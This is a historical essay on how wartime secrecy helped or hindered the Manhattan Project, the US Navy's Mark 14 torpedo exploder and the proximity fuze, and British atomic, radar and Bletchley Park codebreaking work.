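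Oppenheimer asked for the reports and quickly saw the value of an idea the reviewers had rejected. The main enrichment plant then running at Oak Ridge, which used large magnets to separate uranium, would produce more if it were fed even slightly enriched uranium instead of natural uranium. On 28 April 1944 he wrote to Groves that thermal diffusion could raise the plant's output by 30% to 40%, months before Oak Ridge's other big plant, which used gaseous diffusion, was due to help. Groves sent a committee to Philadelphia, and at the end of June he ordered a thermal diffusion plant with more than 2,000 columns. It started that September, but leaks and other faults kept it from running properly until the spring of 1945. A common estimate is that it brought the Hiroshima bomb forward by about a week.

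By a rough calculation, the neglect of thermal diffusion probably delayed production of the uranium for a bomb by about two to four weeks. Goldberg writes that there would not have been enough uranium for a second bomb of the Hiroshima type before January 1946, so the plants needed about five months to make a bomb's worth. If slightly enriched feed had raised their output by a third from the beginning, as Oppenheimer hoped, they would have reached the required amount when they actually had three-quarters of it, about five weeks earlier. The actual thermal diffusion plant raised the proportion of uranium-235 from about 0.7% to 0.85%, roughly a fifth, which by the same reasoning would have saved three and a half weeks. The loss was smaller than these figures because the real plant had already gained one of those weeks and, by the spring of 1945, gaseous diffusion was also supplying enriched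 feed.

Not all of that was due to secrecy. The reviewers of early 1943 had Abelson's results, and one of them had the right idea. Groves later accepted Oppenheimer's view that the reviewers had made a serious error of judgement, since nobody had properly considered thermal diffusion as one part of a larger process. But secrecy prolonged the error. The people who best understood how the bomb's schedule depended on uranium were at Los Alamos, and for about a year none of them had an official reason to see Abelson's reports. When one finally did, he found a use for them within weeks.

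Rivalry between the services is harder to separate from secrecy, because the Army kept its distance from the Navy largely by not sharing information. Under the same need-to-know rules, Oppenheimer would probably still not have known about the method even if the two services had been on excellent terms. He could have read about it in 1943 if the project had been open, despite the rivalry. Secrecy therefore seems more important than the rivalry. If secrecy accounts for about half the delay and the reviewers' mistake for most of the rest, secrecy delayed the project by one or two weeks, which matters in a war but is far less than eighteen months.

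### A danger nobody had explained

Feynman described the other episode in a talk about his time at Los Alamos. Staff at Oak Ridge were handling uranium in solution without knowing that enough of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos, saw how they moved it, and asked whether they would treat enriched uranium the same way. They saw no reason not to. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had assumed that smaller amounts were safe. It did not know that water slows neutrons, which allows a far smaller amount to react. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed anyone standing nearby, though there would not have been an explosion like Hiroshima's.

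Los Alamos worked out safe arrangements, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain them. He told Feynman to say, if the officers objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how it worked. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman then told the plant's engineers about neutrons, and they changed their designs.

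By Groves's own rule, the staff should have had this information from the start, because they could not do their jobs safely without it. But the officers who decided what the staff needed to know did not understand the hazard, and the staff could hardly ask about a danger they had never heard of. Scientists at Los Alamos understood the physics but could not see what was happening on the factory floor, so the problem went undiscovered until someone who knew the physics visited the plant.

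Oppenheimer's sentence was also clever management. Until then, an officer took a personal risk only by revealing the secret, since he might be blamed for a leak. Now he would be responsible for any accident if he refused to reveal it. To agree, he only had to admit that a few more people had a need to know, which did not require abandoning compartmentalization.

Feynman is the main witness here, and his memory was not always reliable, but the physics in his account is sound. In 1958, long after the bomb had stopped being a secret, a solution of enriched uranium collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and set off a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers. Such a danger could go unnoticed through secrecy or ordinary carelessness.

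### Working without knowing why

Most people at the factories knew only their own task and often did not know what their building produced. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, officials at the magnetic enrichment plant gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Security staff could not explain the reason for the secrecy, so they appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front.

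This seems to have worked reasonably well. By early 1944 most of the project's staff had accepted compartmentalization. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that the censorship of letters frustrated everyone at Los Alamos, but that many veterans of the project later argued it had been essential. They said so after the project had succeeded and the war had ended. People who hated the work and left are less likely to appear in collections of veterans' memories.

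In one case, uninformed workers even did better than experts. The operators at the magnetic plant were mostly young local women who watched dials and turned knobs to keep the readings steady. Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who ran the project's daily business under Groves, noticed that they were producing more than the Berkeley scientists who had developed the machines. He proposed a contest to Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, and the women won. According to Nichols, they won because the scientists could not resist investigating every small fluctuation, while the operators simply corrected it.

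This is the best evidence for Groves's claim that compartments kept people on their task, although Nichols was hardly neutral. It also looks like the opposite of what happened to Feynman's computing group after his lecture. The results probably differ because the women had a fixed procedure to carry out, and curiosity got in the way of it, whereas Feynman's soldiers had a procedure they could improve, and some understanding of it helped them. The contest also could not show whether the operators would have done even better if they had known what they were making.

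Oral histories record another kind of harm. Mary Lowe Michel, a typist at one of the enrichment plants, said in 2005 that the news of Hiroshima had surprised her. People danced in the streets for hours, but it bothered her that she had played a small part in the bombing, and she went to her room and cried. Secrecy had taken away her chance to decide whether she wanted to do the work, though she was not complaining that it had made the work worse or duller.

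Michel's story appears in *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation* (Borpujari, 2021), a conference draft on how the project kept so many people committed to a secret they did not know. Borpujari's answer is "open secrecy", in which managers can tell staff that a secret exists, something about its importance, or part of its content. People who know this much are not full insiders, but they don't feel completely shut out. The organisation gets some of the loyalty that comes from including people, but does not have to reveal the whole secret.

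The idea is plausible and fits the appeals to patriotism at Oak Ridge. Borpujari also cites a 2005 study of high-technology firms by D. R. Hannah, in which employees with access to sensitive information felt more obliged to protect it than employees with no access. But people who feel obliged to keep secrets don't necessarily do better work. The Manhattan Project is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and there is no similar project that told its workers nothing to compare it with. Wartime patriotism or steady wages might have kept people at their posts just as well.

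Feynman's computing group is a difficult case for the theory. The soldiers knew there was a secret, but by his account they worked well only after they heard what it was. Hints may be less useful where the work needs initiative. The staff handling uranium at Oak Ridge also knew they were part of something secret and important, but commitment would not have helped them recognize that their containers were dangerous.

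## The US Navy's secret torpedo exploder

The US Navy's Mark 6 exploder was a secret device meant to detonate a torpedo beneath a ship. Work on it began in 1922, and submarines took it to war in December 1941 in the Mark 14, their main torpedo. The exploder and the torpedo had three serious faults between them, and the Navy needed twenty-one months of fighting to isolate them all. Secrecy helps to explain one of the faults. The other two would probably have gone undetected even without secrecy, because the Navy hardly ever tested its torpedoes the way it meant to use them.

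### A secret device and two live shots

After the First World War, navies protected the sides of their battleships with armour and outer compartments that absorbed the blast of a torpedo. An explosion under the keel would avoid these defences and might break the ship in two. The Mark 6 exploder was designed to detect a ship overhead by the disturbance its steel caused in the Earth's magnetic field. A coil turned the disturbance into a small voltage, and vacuum tubes amplified the voltage enough to release a firing pin. The exploder also had a contact pistol, which released the same pin if the torpedo struck something.

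The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons department, gave the project to its torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) likens the project to a modern "black project" and notes that security rules restricted who could land on the station's island. According to the fullest account of the secrecy, the chapter *Torpedoes* in the Bureau's official history (Rowland and Boyd, 1953), a selected group at Newport did all the assembly and testing in seclusion, and even the people working on the mechanism had only a vague idea of what it was. The fleet did not know that the exploder existed. It received a dummy, the Mark 5, which was identical except that it lacked the magnetic part. The Bureau wrote a service manual for the real exploder but, for security reasons, locked it in a safe instead of printing it.

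In May 1926 the station fired two live torpedoes at an obsolete submarine, the L-8. Frank Blazich of the National Museum of American History writes in a U.S. Naval Institute article that the first torpedo passed underneath without exploding and the second broke the submarine in two. Rowland and Boyd write that the first shot sank the target, but they seem to be wrong. An article in The Submarine Review describes an official photograph of a torpedo passing under the L-8 and leaving only a trail of bubbles.

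One success in two shots is almost no evidence of reliability. An exploder that works 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time are equally likely to produce that result (the probability is 18% for each). Yet the Navy did not fire another live torpedo with a magnetic exploder at a target before the war. Because the Earth's magnetic field varies with latitude, it fired about a hundred torpedoes near the equator with instruments in place of warheads, but it carried out most of its tests at the same magnetic latitude. The Chief of Naval Operations offered the Bureau an old destroyer, due for scrapping, as a target. However, he forbade a live warhead and wanted the Bureau to pay for refloating the ship if a torpedo sank it by mistake, and the Bureau declined.

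The one useful outside review came in 1939, when Newport reported that some exploders were going off early for no reason it could find, and the Bureau sent a physicist to investigate. In about a week, the physicist and some assistants found four causes and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the device properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but these were inadequate too. In the summer of 1941 the Bureau's new chief, Admiral William Blandy, began training selected officers and issuing a limited number of exploders to the fleet, too late for the fleet to test them before the war.

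### How the faults hid one another

The early results were dismal. Matthews cites 45 attacks during the defence of the Philippine island of Luzon, in which submarines fired at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships.

One reason was that the Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep. Its depth control measured water pressure, but it was placed where the reading was wrong. The recorder that Newport used to check the depth was also badly placed and made the same error, so the two instruments agreed. The practice heads were also lighter than the real warheads, which had become heavier over time. Newport sometimes checked the depth by firing torpedoes through nets, but the nets did not hang straight in a current, and when the results differed from the recorder's, the staff trusted the recorder.

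When a captain in early 1942 followed the Bureau's advice and set a torpedo to pass ten feet under a ship, it actually passed about twenty feet under, often too far away for the exploder to work. If it failed to explode, the captain could blame the aim, the depth control or the exploder. He also learned nothing about the contact pistol, because the torpedo had not touched the hull. Sometimes a torpedo aimed at a ship's side ran underneath it instead and the magnetic part set it off, so the attack looked like a success despite the depth error.

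Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in western Australia, took his captains' complaints seriously. On 20 June 1942 he had a submarine fire at a fishing net, and a torpedo set to run at a depth of ten feet went through it at twenty-five. Two more shots the next day suggested an average error of eleven feet. By then, submarines had fired some 800 torpedoes in combat. The Bureau objected that Lockwood's crews had not balanced the torpedoes correctly, so he repeated the test and got the same result. On 1 August the Bureau accepted that the torpedoes ran ten feet too deep.

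With the depth corrected, more torpedoes came within range of a ship's magnetic field, and some exploded as soon as they entered it, up to fifty feet short of the hull. Through a periscope this could look like a hit. Submariners believed that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau, relying on combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2%. In June 1943 (July, according to Rowland and Boyd) Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic part of the exploder. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had worked on the exploder at Newport as a young officer and by then commanded the submarines in Australia, kept using the magnetic part for several more months.

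Switching off the magnetic part stopped the early explosions, but every torpedo now depended on its contact pistol. On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa fired fifteen torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. The first two salvos crippled it, but none of the later torpedoes exploded, although the crew believed most had hit. The captain took his one remaining torpedo back to Pearl Harbor for examination.

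At the end of August, Lockwood, who had moved to Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired at the underwater cliffs of a Hawaiian island. The third failed to explode, and a diver attached a line to its live warhead so the Navy could recover it. To learn more without risking another diver, Lockwood's staff filled dummy warheads with sand and dropped them ninety feet from a crane onto steel plates. When the warhead landed squarely, the exploder failed seven times out of ten. The firing pin had to slide at right angles to the torpedo's direction of travel, and a hard, square impact bent its guides or jammed it against them. Glancing hits failed half as often, so captains who aimed for a right-angled hit had been making failures more likely.

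The repair was simple. Workshops at Pearl Harbor made lighter parts for the firing pin, some of them from the propellers of Japanese aircraft shot down in the 1941 attack, and the first corrected torpedoes went to sea in September 1943. Meanwhile, the Bureau had found the same fault by firing torpedoes at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay.

### Secrecy and the other causes

Rowland and Boyd are unusually frank for official historians. They write that the Bureau's torpedo work between the wars was not properly scientific, that its tests were unrealistic, and that it saved money in the wrong places. They also say security became such a fetish that measures meant to conceal a device from an enemy "actually hid its defects from those who made the regulations." But they later judge that secrecy and poor testing were hardly more to blame than the exploder's extreme complexity. Secrecy is probably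 also a more comfortable explanation for the Bureau than poor engineering, because excessive caution sounds better. The effect of secrecy is easier to judge by taking each fault separately.

Secrecy did not hide the depth error. In 1938, destroyer crews practising off California saw torpedoes come up from ninety feet of water with mud on their heads, and their commander complained. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud. The older Mark 10 torpedo, which had a simple contact exploder, also ran about four feet too deep.

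Secrecy does not explain the failure of the contact pistol either. The fleet's dummy exploders had the same mechanism, but practice torpedoes were always set to run under their targets to prevent damage, so exercises never tested it on impact. The torpedo station at Newport had noticed friction on the firing pin in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring. This worked until the Bureau of Ordnance made its torpedoes faster, and nobody properly repeated the test afterwards. The Navy could have found the fault in peacetime by dropping sand-filled warheads from a crane.

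The case against secrecy is much stronger for the magnetic part. Practice torpedoes already ran under their targets, so each could have tested whether the exploder detected a ship, at little extra cost and in the waters where the fleet sailed. Rowland and Boyd make this point, and they take how quickly the fleet found faults during the war as a sign of what introducing the exploder earlier could have achieved. Even after 1941, the exploder remained so highly classified that the people who maintained it barely knew how it worked.

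But the Bureau probably would not have listened. It had dismissed the destroyers' complaint in 1938 and had not properly acted on the physicist's warning in 1939. In early 1942 it sent an expert to Pearl Harbor who, according to an officer there, found nothing wrong with the crews' procedures and then blamed the crews in his report. The Bureau had some excuse for its confidence. In mid-1943 the Pacific submarine command reported only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, presumably because captains had recorded most other contact failures as misses. But the exploder was not secret from the Bureau, which could have run the drop test itself at any time.

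Small budgets are the other common explanation. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* suggests that the Mark 14 could have done far more damage, and sooner, if the Navy had paid for realistic testing before the war. Torpedoes were expensive, at about $10,000 each, but ten live shots would have cost about 1.3% of the nearly $7.5 million Newport spent in 1936, plus the price of a hulk. The tests would have been harder to afford earlier in the Depression. The exploder also suffered less from budget cuts than other underwater weapons did. In a furious wartime letter to Newport, Blandy wrote that much of the work could and should have been done years earlier, even with the limited funds of peacetime. He ordered that the Bureau never again adopt a torpedo device without testing it under battle-like conditions.

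The technology was also difficult, and foreign navies struggled with it. The Submarine Review calls the exploder in Germany's electric torpedo unreliable. In May 1941 British aircraft mistakenly attacked their own cruiser Sheffield, and several of their torpedoes, which had magnetic exploders, blew up on hitting the water. These failures make it less likely that Newport's particular rules were the main cause of the American failure. But the foreign exploders were also military secrets, so their failures do not show that an open program would have had the same problems.

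The secrecy also provided little security. Britain, Germany and Italy had magnetic exploders before the war, and Japan did not use one because it thought them impractical. The Bureau had feared that an enemy would develop countermeasures, and Japan may have learned enough to do so despite the secrecy, though the evidence is inconclusive.

### The proximity fuze

The radio proximity fuze, another of the Bureau's projects, helps separate the effects of secrecy from those of poor testing. The fuze was a small transmitter and receiver in the nose of an anti-aircraft shell. It picked up its own signal reflected from an aircraft and exploded the shell when the reflection became strong enough, so gunners no longer needed a direct hit or an exact time setting. Work began in August 1940 under a civilian research committee and moved in 1942 to a new laboratory run by Johns Hopkins University.

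The proximity fuze was at least as secret as the exploder. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's present-day ship and weapons command, even the combination of the words "proximity" and "fuze" was classified. Most of the factory workers who assembled the fuzes did not know what they were for. For almost two years the Allies fired them only over water, so that no enemy could recover a dud.

Yet the VT fuze's developers tested it constantly. *APL and the VT Fuze*, a short history by Johns Hopkins APL, describes tests of every component, then firings at a full-sized aircraft hung from a balloon and at chicken-wire models strung between towers. In August 1942 the cruiser Cleveland fired at three radio-controlled aircraft and destroyed them all on the first day. When production started that autumn, the Navy flew 10% of each day's fuzes back across the country for testing. *The Submarine Review* points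 out that the Bureau required a success rate of only 50% before production, the same rate the exploder had achieved in 1926. However, the exploder's rate came from just two shots, while the fuze met the standard in a test of a whole batch.

In 1943 the fuze was in about a quarter of the five-inch anti-aircraft shells the Navy fired, and those shells accounted for about half the aircraft brought down, which made each one roughly three times as effective as a shell with an older fuze. The enemy never produced an equivalent or found a way to jam it, so this secrecy protected a real advantage.

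A program can therefore be very secret and still test its work thoroughly. The comparison is not entirely fair to Newport, because the fuze project had wartime money, hundreds of staff and help from many companies and universities, and shells cost far less than torpedoes to use up in tests. But the two projects also differed in how early they involved the people who would use the weapons. Three scientists from the Johns Hopkins laboratory were commissioned as naval officers and went to the Pacific with the first fuzes to help train gunners. The submariners who would depend on Newport's exploder were not told about it until a few months before the war.

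## British wartime secrecy: fission, radar and codebreaking

Britain, like the United States, gave much of its secret wartime research to university scientists, but its programs differed widely in how much those scientists could tell one another. The committee that studied the atomic bomb at first excluded the two physicists who had shown that it might work. Radar scientists and the officers who used their equipment debated their problems together. At Bletchley Park, the country estate where the codebreakers worked, people in one hut often did not know what people in the next hut did. Secrecy did some harm in all three programs. It also contributed to the most damaging failure, the long German success against the Allied convoy cipher, although slow administration probably contributed more.

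### The bomb committee and its missing authors

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had time to think about uranium partly because secrecy kept them out of radar research. Both were refugees from the Nazis, and in 1940 both were at the University of Birmingham, where the physicist Mark Oliphant's team was developing radar for the Admiralty. Binnie (2006) writes in *Oliphant, the Father of Atomic Energy* that foreign scientists could not join such work and had to continue their own research. In March they wrote a memorandum arguing that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, when most physicists had assumed it would take tons. Peierls typed it himself because they did not want to trust a secretary with it.

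Oliphant passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air defence, and on 10 April a small group led by the physicist George Thomson met to study it. The group, which became known as the MAUD Committee, did not include Frisch or Peierls. Once their memorandum became top secret, officials would not let them see it again, according to the University of Birmingham's *Rudolf Peierls*. Frisch was legally an enemy alien. Peierls had been a British citizen since February, but restrictions on his research continued through the first year of the war.

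Peierls protested that he and Frisch had already thought about many of the questions the committee would have to answer. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* describes how Thomson then arranged for them to serve as consultants. They joined a technical subcommittee but not the main committee, so they could help with the physics but had no say in policy. Their initial exclusion probably did little harm because it was short and Thomson could correct it himself. In a larger organisation, the protest might never have reached anyone who understood it.

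Judging people by nationality was a poor way to predict who would leak, and it ignored what they could contribute. Officials had some reason to be wary of émigrés, since Peierls later brought in Klaus Fuchs, who went on to spy at Los Alamos, but they had cleared Fuchs.

### Briggs's safe

By the summer of 1941 the MAUD Committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Britain had sent the committee's findings to Lyman Briggs, head of the American Uranium Committee, but had received no useful reply. When Oliphant flew to the United States in August on radar business, Thomson asked him to find out why.

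Binnie writes that the report had lain unread in Briggs's safe. Oliphant, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, remembered it slightly differently, saying that Briggs had locked the reports away and had not shown them to his committee. *Marcus Laurence Elwin Mark Oliphant*, an obituary in Physics Today, gives the reason as the United States being "not at war." The best evidence is a letter of 9 August, quoted by Lee (2022) in *Crucial?*, in which Oliphant told Thomson that Briggs had a "mild mania about this secrecy business". The members of the Uranium Committee had been chosen to judge exactly this kind of material, so even a strict need-to-know rule would have let them read it.

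However, the MAUD report also reached the American government without going through Briggs. In July the American research office in London sent a copy to Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two men with most influence over the American work, so they had it several weeks before Oliphant arrived. Binnie says that Oliphant failed to interest either man, but they may simply have been unwilling to discuss a secret report with a visitor.

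Bush and Conant also kept the report to themselves. On 9 October, when Bush asked Arthur Compton's review committee to look at the bomb again, he told Compton only that he had received a "communication from Britain", according to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020). Bush wanted an independent check, which is a respectable reason for withholding a report. But the check was not very independent, because Oliphant had visited Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley in late September and given him a summary of the British findings, which Lawrence had discussed with Conant and Compton.

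Oliphant had no authority to do this, and wrote in a memorandum to Oppenheimer that he was acting as an individual. A month earlier he had also written a four-page summary of the secret findings for the Australian minister in Washington, who had never heard of the project. The minister sent it to his prime minister, but the government changed soon afterwards and almost nothing happened. Szilard later joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one. Oliphant's disclosure at Berkeley mattered because Lawrence had the equipment, standing and temperament to act on it.

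The Nuclear Museum dates the first British reports to Briggs to about March 1941, and on 9 October Roosevelt authorised Bush to find out whether a bomb could be made. The locked safe can therefore account for at most about seven months of delay, and probably much less. In June, Bush's research committee approved only $241,000 of the $583,000 that Briggs wanted for uranium research, although Bush already knew what the British were concluding. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) reports that Oliphant had also met Enrico Fermi, the leading reactor physicist in the United States, that spring and found him uninterested in bombs. Some people would have remained sceptical even if they had read the British papers. A delay of a month or two seems a fairer estimate.

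Britain's leaders lost more by being secretive with the United States. In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their atomic work or even run it jointly. Churchill replied coolly two months later. By June 1942, when he proposed pooling everything on equal terms, the Americans were ahead and Roosevelt was no longer interested. Lee counts this among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with the United States. The British had treated their knowledge as something to bargain with, but it was losing value as American scientists worked out the same things for themselves.

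### Sunday Soviets

A. P. Rowe, who ran the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), the main British centre for airborne radar, began holding weekend meetings there where senior air force officers, officials and industrialists discussed secret problems with his scientists. The scientists called them "Sunday Soviets" because rank was supposed not to matter, and a junior physicist could tell an air marshal that he was wrong. Purbeck Radar, a local history group, says that Rowe wanted good communication between commanders, researchers and industry. At the meetings, officers could describe what was going wrong over Germany to scientists who knew what their equipment might be able to do about it.

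The result most often credited to these meetings is H2S, a radar that gave bomber crews a rough map of the ground below. In August 1941 a government study of bombing photographs had found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. At a Sunday Soviet that October, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, discussed with TRE staff how bombers could find targets their crews could not see. One TRE group was already developing a short-wavelength radar for night fighters. Within about a week its scientists had flown a set over southern England and found that towns stood out clearly from the countryside. Bombers first used H2S in January 1943.

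Radar researchers had noticed differences in echoes from the ground before the war, so the idea was not entirely new when the meeting took place. The meeting seems to have brought an urgent problem to people who had a possible solution in their workshop. They might also have heard about the problem through official channels, but probably later, and a written request for better navigation might have gone to a different group.

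Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar*, a book review, describes close cooperation between scientists and officers as a distinctive feature of British radar and judges it successful. Robert Watson-Watt, who had led the early radar work, called the researchers' close connection with operational planning the key to success, though he had helped to build that arrangement. British radar also had generous funding and an early start, so the meetings do not explain all of the program's success. Still, H2S is a reasonably clear case of ideas crossing a boundary that ordinary need-to-know rules would have kept closed. The discussions were also compatible with strict external secrecy because everyone in the room was authorized to be there.

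### Window

TRE also developed Window, a way of jamming radar that Britain held back for more than a year. Aircraft dropped bundles of metal foil strips, each cut to about half the wavelength of an enemy radar so that it reflected the signal strongly. A few bundles could look like a whole formation of bombers. The physicist Joan Curran worked out a practical version in early 1942. Cherwell and the commanders of Britain's fighter defences objected to using it because the Germans would immediately understand it and could drop the same foil over England.

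The air force finally used Window on the night of 24 July 1943, against Hamburg. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%. In the preceding months it had lost about 4.7% of the aircraft it sent to the Ruhr, and at that rate it would have lost 37 over Hamburg. Window therefore saved roughly 25 bombers in one night, most of them with crews of seven. The defences of the two places differed, but the drop is so large that Window must have caused much of it.

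The Germans already had the same invention, which they called Düppel, and were also keeping it secret. By most accounts Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, had restricted further work on it for fear that the British would get the idea.

The effect on countermeasures differed between Britain and Germany. The British held back Window but continued to study it. In 1942 they tested it against their own night-fighter radar, found that the radar was vulnerable, and used the delay to look for sets that would cope better. German radar engineers had made far fewer preparations and had to improvise after Hamburg. Within months they had devices that distinguished moving aircraft from drifting foil, and they were introducing a night-fighter radar on a longer wavelength that the existing strips hardly affected. They could presumably have started this work a year earlier if more of them had been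 free to study the threat.

It is harder to say whether the British should have used Window sooner. By 1943 the German bomber force was too weak to make much use of the foil, and the British suffered heavy bomber losses over Germany while they held Window back to keep the Germans from copying it. But using it in the spring of 1942 would have given the Germans an extra year to find a countermeasure. Keeping a weapon secret until the right moment can be sensible, but Göring was wrong to restrict the research that would have shown how vulnerable his defences were.

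### The huts at Bletchley Park

The German armed forces enciphered their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. Its settings usually changed every day, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to find each new setting before they could read the messages. On 22 May 1940 they broke the key that the German air force used most (Gilbert, 2010).

Bletchley Park organised the work in pairs of huts. Hut 6 broke German army and air force Enigma and passed the deciphered text to Hut 3, which translated it and decided who should receive it. Huts 8 and 4 did the same for naval Enigma. The rules forbade staff to discuss their work outside their own section, even with friends at meals. Members of the Women's Royal Naval Service ran the bombes, the machines that tested possible Enigma settings. They knew when a bombe had found a possible setting but rarely heard what the messages said.

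These compartments matched the stages of handling a message, so keeping the huts apart did relatively little harm. A codebreaker in Hut 6 did not need to know where a German squadron was going to find the next day's setting. The people in charge also talked across the divisions, partly because Huts 6 and 8 had to share the bombes. Staff sometimes learned what their work had achieved. After the British victory over the Italian fleet at Matapan in 1941, Admiral Andrew Cunningham came to thank the section that had read the Italian messages.

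In late 1939 the mathematician Gordon Welchman was working on German call signs in a separate building when he thought of a way to find Enigma settings with perforated sheets. When he told Dilly Knox, the senior Enigma codebreaker, he learned that a colleague was already making the sheets. Knox was difficult to work with, and may have been as much to blame for the duplicated work as any security rule. Soon afterwards Welchman thought of a change to the wiring of the bombe and showed it to Alan Turing, who had designed the machine. Turing was incredulous at first but soon agreed, and the change made the bombe far more effective. A strict rule confining Welchman to call signs would have prevented his conversation with Turing.

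Secrecy also made it hard for Bletchley to get staff. On 21 October 1941 Turing, Welchman and their colleagues Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry wrote directly to Churchill. They told him a shortage of clerks was delaying the naval keys by at least twelve hours every day, and tired typists could not keep up with messages from the Middle East. They needed only a few dozen people, but had spent months asking through the normal channels. They thought the authorities they dealt with did not appreciate how important the work was.

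Most of those authorities could not have appreciated it, because few of them were allowed to know what Bletchley did. To an official allocating typists, Bletchley was a small, obscure office competing with the rest of the war effort. Churchill read the decrypts and had visited the site that September, so he understood what twelve hours' delay meant. He ordered his staff to give the codebreakers all they wanted and marked the order "Action this day". An open organisation would also have had to wait for typists, who were scarce everywhere in 1941, but it could have explained why it should come first.

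### The convoy cipher

The German navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, was reading Allied messages while Bletchley was reading German ones. Its greatest success was against Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British, Americans and Canadians used to direct Atlantic convoys. Unlike Enigma, this was a book cipher. A clerk looked up a number for each word or phrase, then disguised it by adding numbers from a table. The cipher became easier to break as more messages used the same part of the table, and the convoys generated many messages.

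The Germans broke into the cipher in March 1942, according to Joseph's *Revealed*, a newspaper article based on interviews with historians and veterans. Bletchley found out in August, but the Admiralty did not replace the cipher until June 1943. An account published by the Naval Historical Society of Australia says that by December 1942 the Germans were reading 80% of the messages sent in it. New precautions stopped them for about two months before they found a way back in. They sometimes read orders to convoys ten or twenty hours before the ships carried them out.

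The division between codebreakers and cipher guardians may explain some of the first five months of delay. The Admiralty had a section of ten people to protect its ciphers, but they relied on Bletchley for expertise. Bletchley assigned two people to the job, and one of them, its head Edward Travis, had little time for it. Bletchley's codebreakers were the people best able to see how an enemy would attack the cipher, but almost all of them were busy attacking German ones. Bletchley also lacked the messages most likely to reveal the problem during the whole period in which it failed to notice it. The U-boats had begun to use a more complicated Enigma machine in February 1942, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December.

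The other ten months of the delay came after the discovery. Ralph Erskine, a historian of wartime codebreaking whom Joseph interviewed, blamed logistics, poor organisation and divided responsibility. The Admiralty knew the cipher was vulnerable but could not quickly produce a new one and distribute it to hundreds of ships. Erskine also thought the experts at Bletchley should have pressed harder. Sarah Baring, who worked at both Bletchley and the Admiralty, blamed the Admiralty. She recalled that its admirals were reluctant to believe intelligence from Enigma because nobody could tell them where it came from. If she was right, secrecy had made a true warning less convincing. But she was defending her old colleagues, and describing how the admirals received intelligence in general rather than this particular warning.

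American records contain much clearer evidence that secrecy delayed proof that the cipher was compromised. The navy's codebreakers in Washington began to suspect it in February 1943, when three groups of U-boats changed position within half an hour to exactly where they could intercept a diverted convoy. The codebreakers reported their suspicions but could not prove them, because they could read the German messages but had no Allied messages to compare them with. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a chapter of the navy's secret history, records that they had to fight even for daily estimates of convoy positions and did not receive the important routing messages.

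In May they deciphered three German messages about expected convoys, and finally gained access to the convoy files. One German message placed a convoy at 43°57' north, 48°25' west. At exactly the same time, an escort ship had reported the convoy at 43°56' north, 48°27' west, less than two miles away. The German position was just the middle of a square on the German navy's map. Allied naval commanders accepted the proof, and a new Allied cipher came into use on 10 June.

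Catching this error required facts from two compartments. The same history gives reasons to doubt that open files would have saved three months. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, a companion chapter, lists three confirmed cases from February to April, and the navy's files in Washington did not contain the Allied message behind any of them. Anglo-American communications were so tangled that probably nobody had a complete set. The Germans had also put their most revealing information in doubly enciphered messages, which were very hard to read. Earlier access might have brought the proof forward by some weeks.

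The British had also recorded cases of the same problem long before May, and the Americans did not have the German messages behind the 1942 cases. Better cooperation between the two navies could have spared the Americans much of their investigation, but it would not necessarily have produced a new cipher sooner, because the British had known since August and were still using the old one.

### What the secrecy of Enigma protected

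The British had a strong reason to limit what people knew about Enigma. When the U-boats changed their machine in February 1942, Bletchley lost the ability to read their messages for ten months. If the Germans had learned that the Allies were reading Enigma, they could have made similar changes throughout their armed forces.

In early 1943 Admiral Erhard Maertens, who ran the German navy's communications, investigated whether the Allies were reading its messages. He argued that British information about two groups of U-boats was too vague to have come from codebreaking, and that direction-finding could explain much of the rest. Then, on 2 February, a British bomber carrying an H2S radar set came down near Rotterdam. The discovery of the set helped keep the codebreaking secret because, according to a history reposted by Weapons and Warfare, it supported Maertens by offering advanced radar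 as another explanation for how the Allies kept finding submarines.

Maertens was responsible for both the German navy's ciphers and its codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, so he commanded the two kinds of expertise that Britain kept apart. He still reached the wrong answer. Putting codebreakers together with the people who protect ciphers does not help much if the person judging a cipher would also be blamed for its failure.

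About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley by the end of the war. For a secret shared by that many people to have even a 50% chance of surviving, each person's chance of leaking it must be no more than about one in 13,000. Compartments limited what most of them could reveal, but thousands must have known or guessed the central fact that Britain was breaking German ciphers. Keeping that fact secret depended mainly on their discretion. In at least one serious leak, John Cairncross, who worked in Hut 3, gave decrypts to the Soviet Union. The Germans never found out about the codebreaking, and the public learned of it only in the 1970s, by which time GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, had made secret discoveries of its own.

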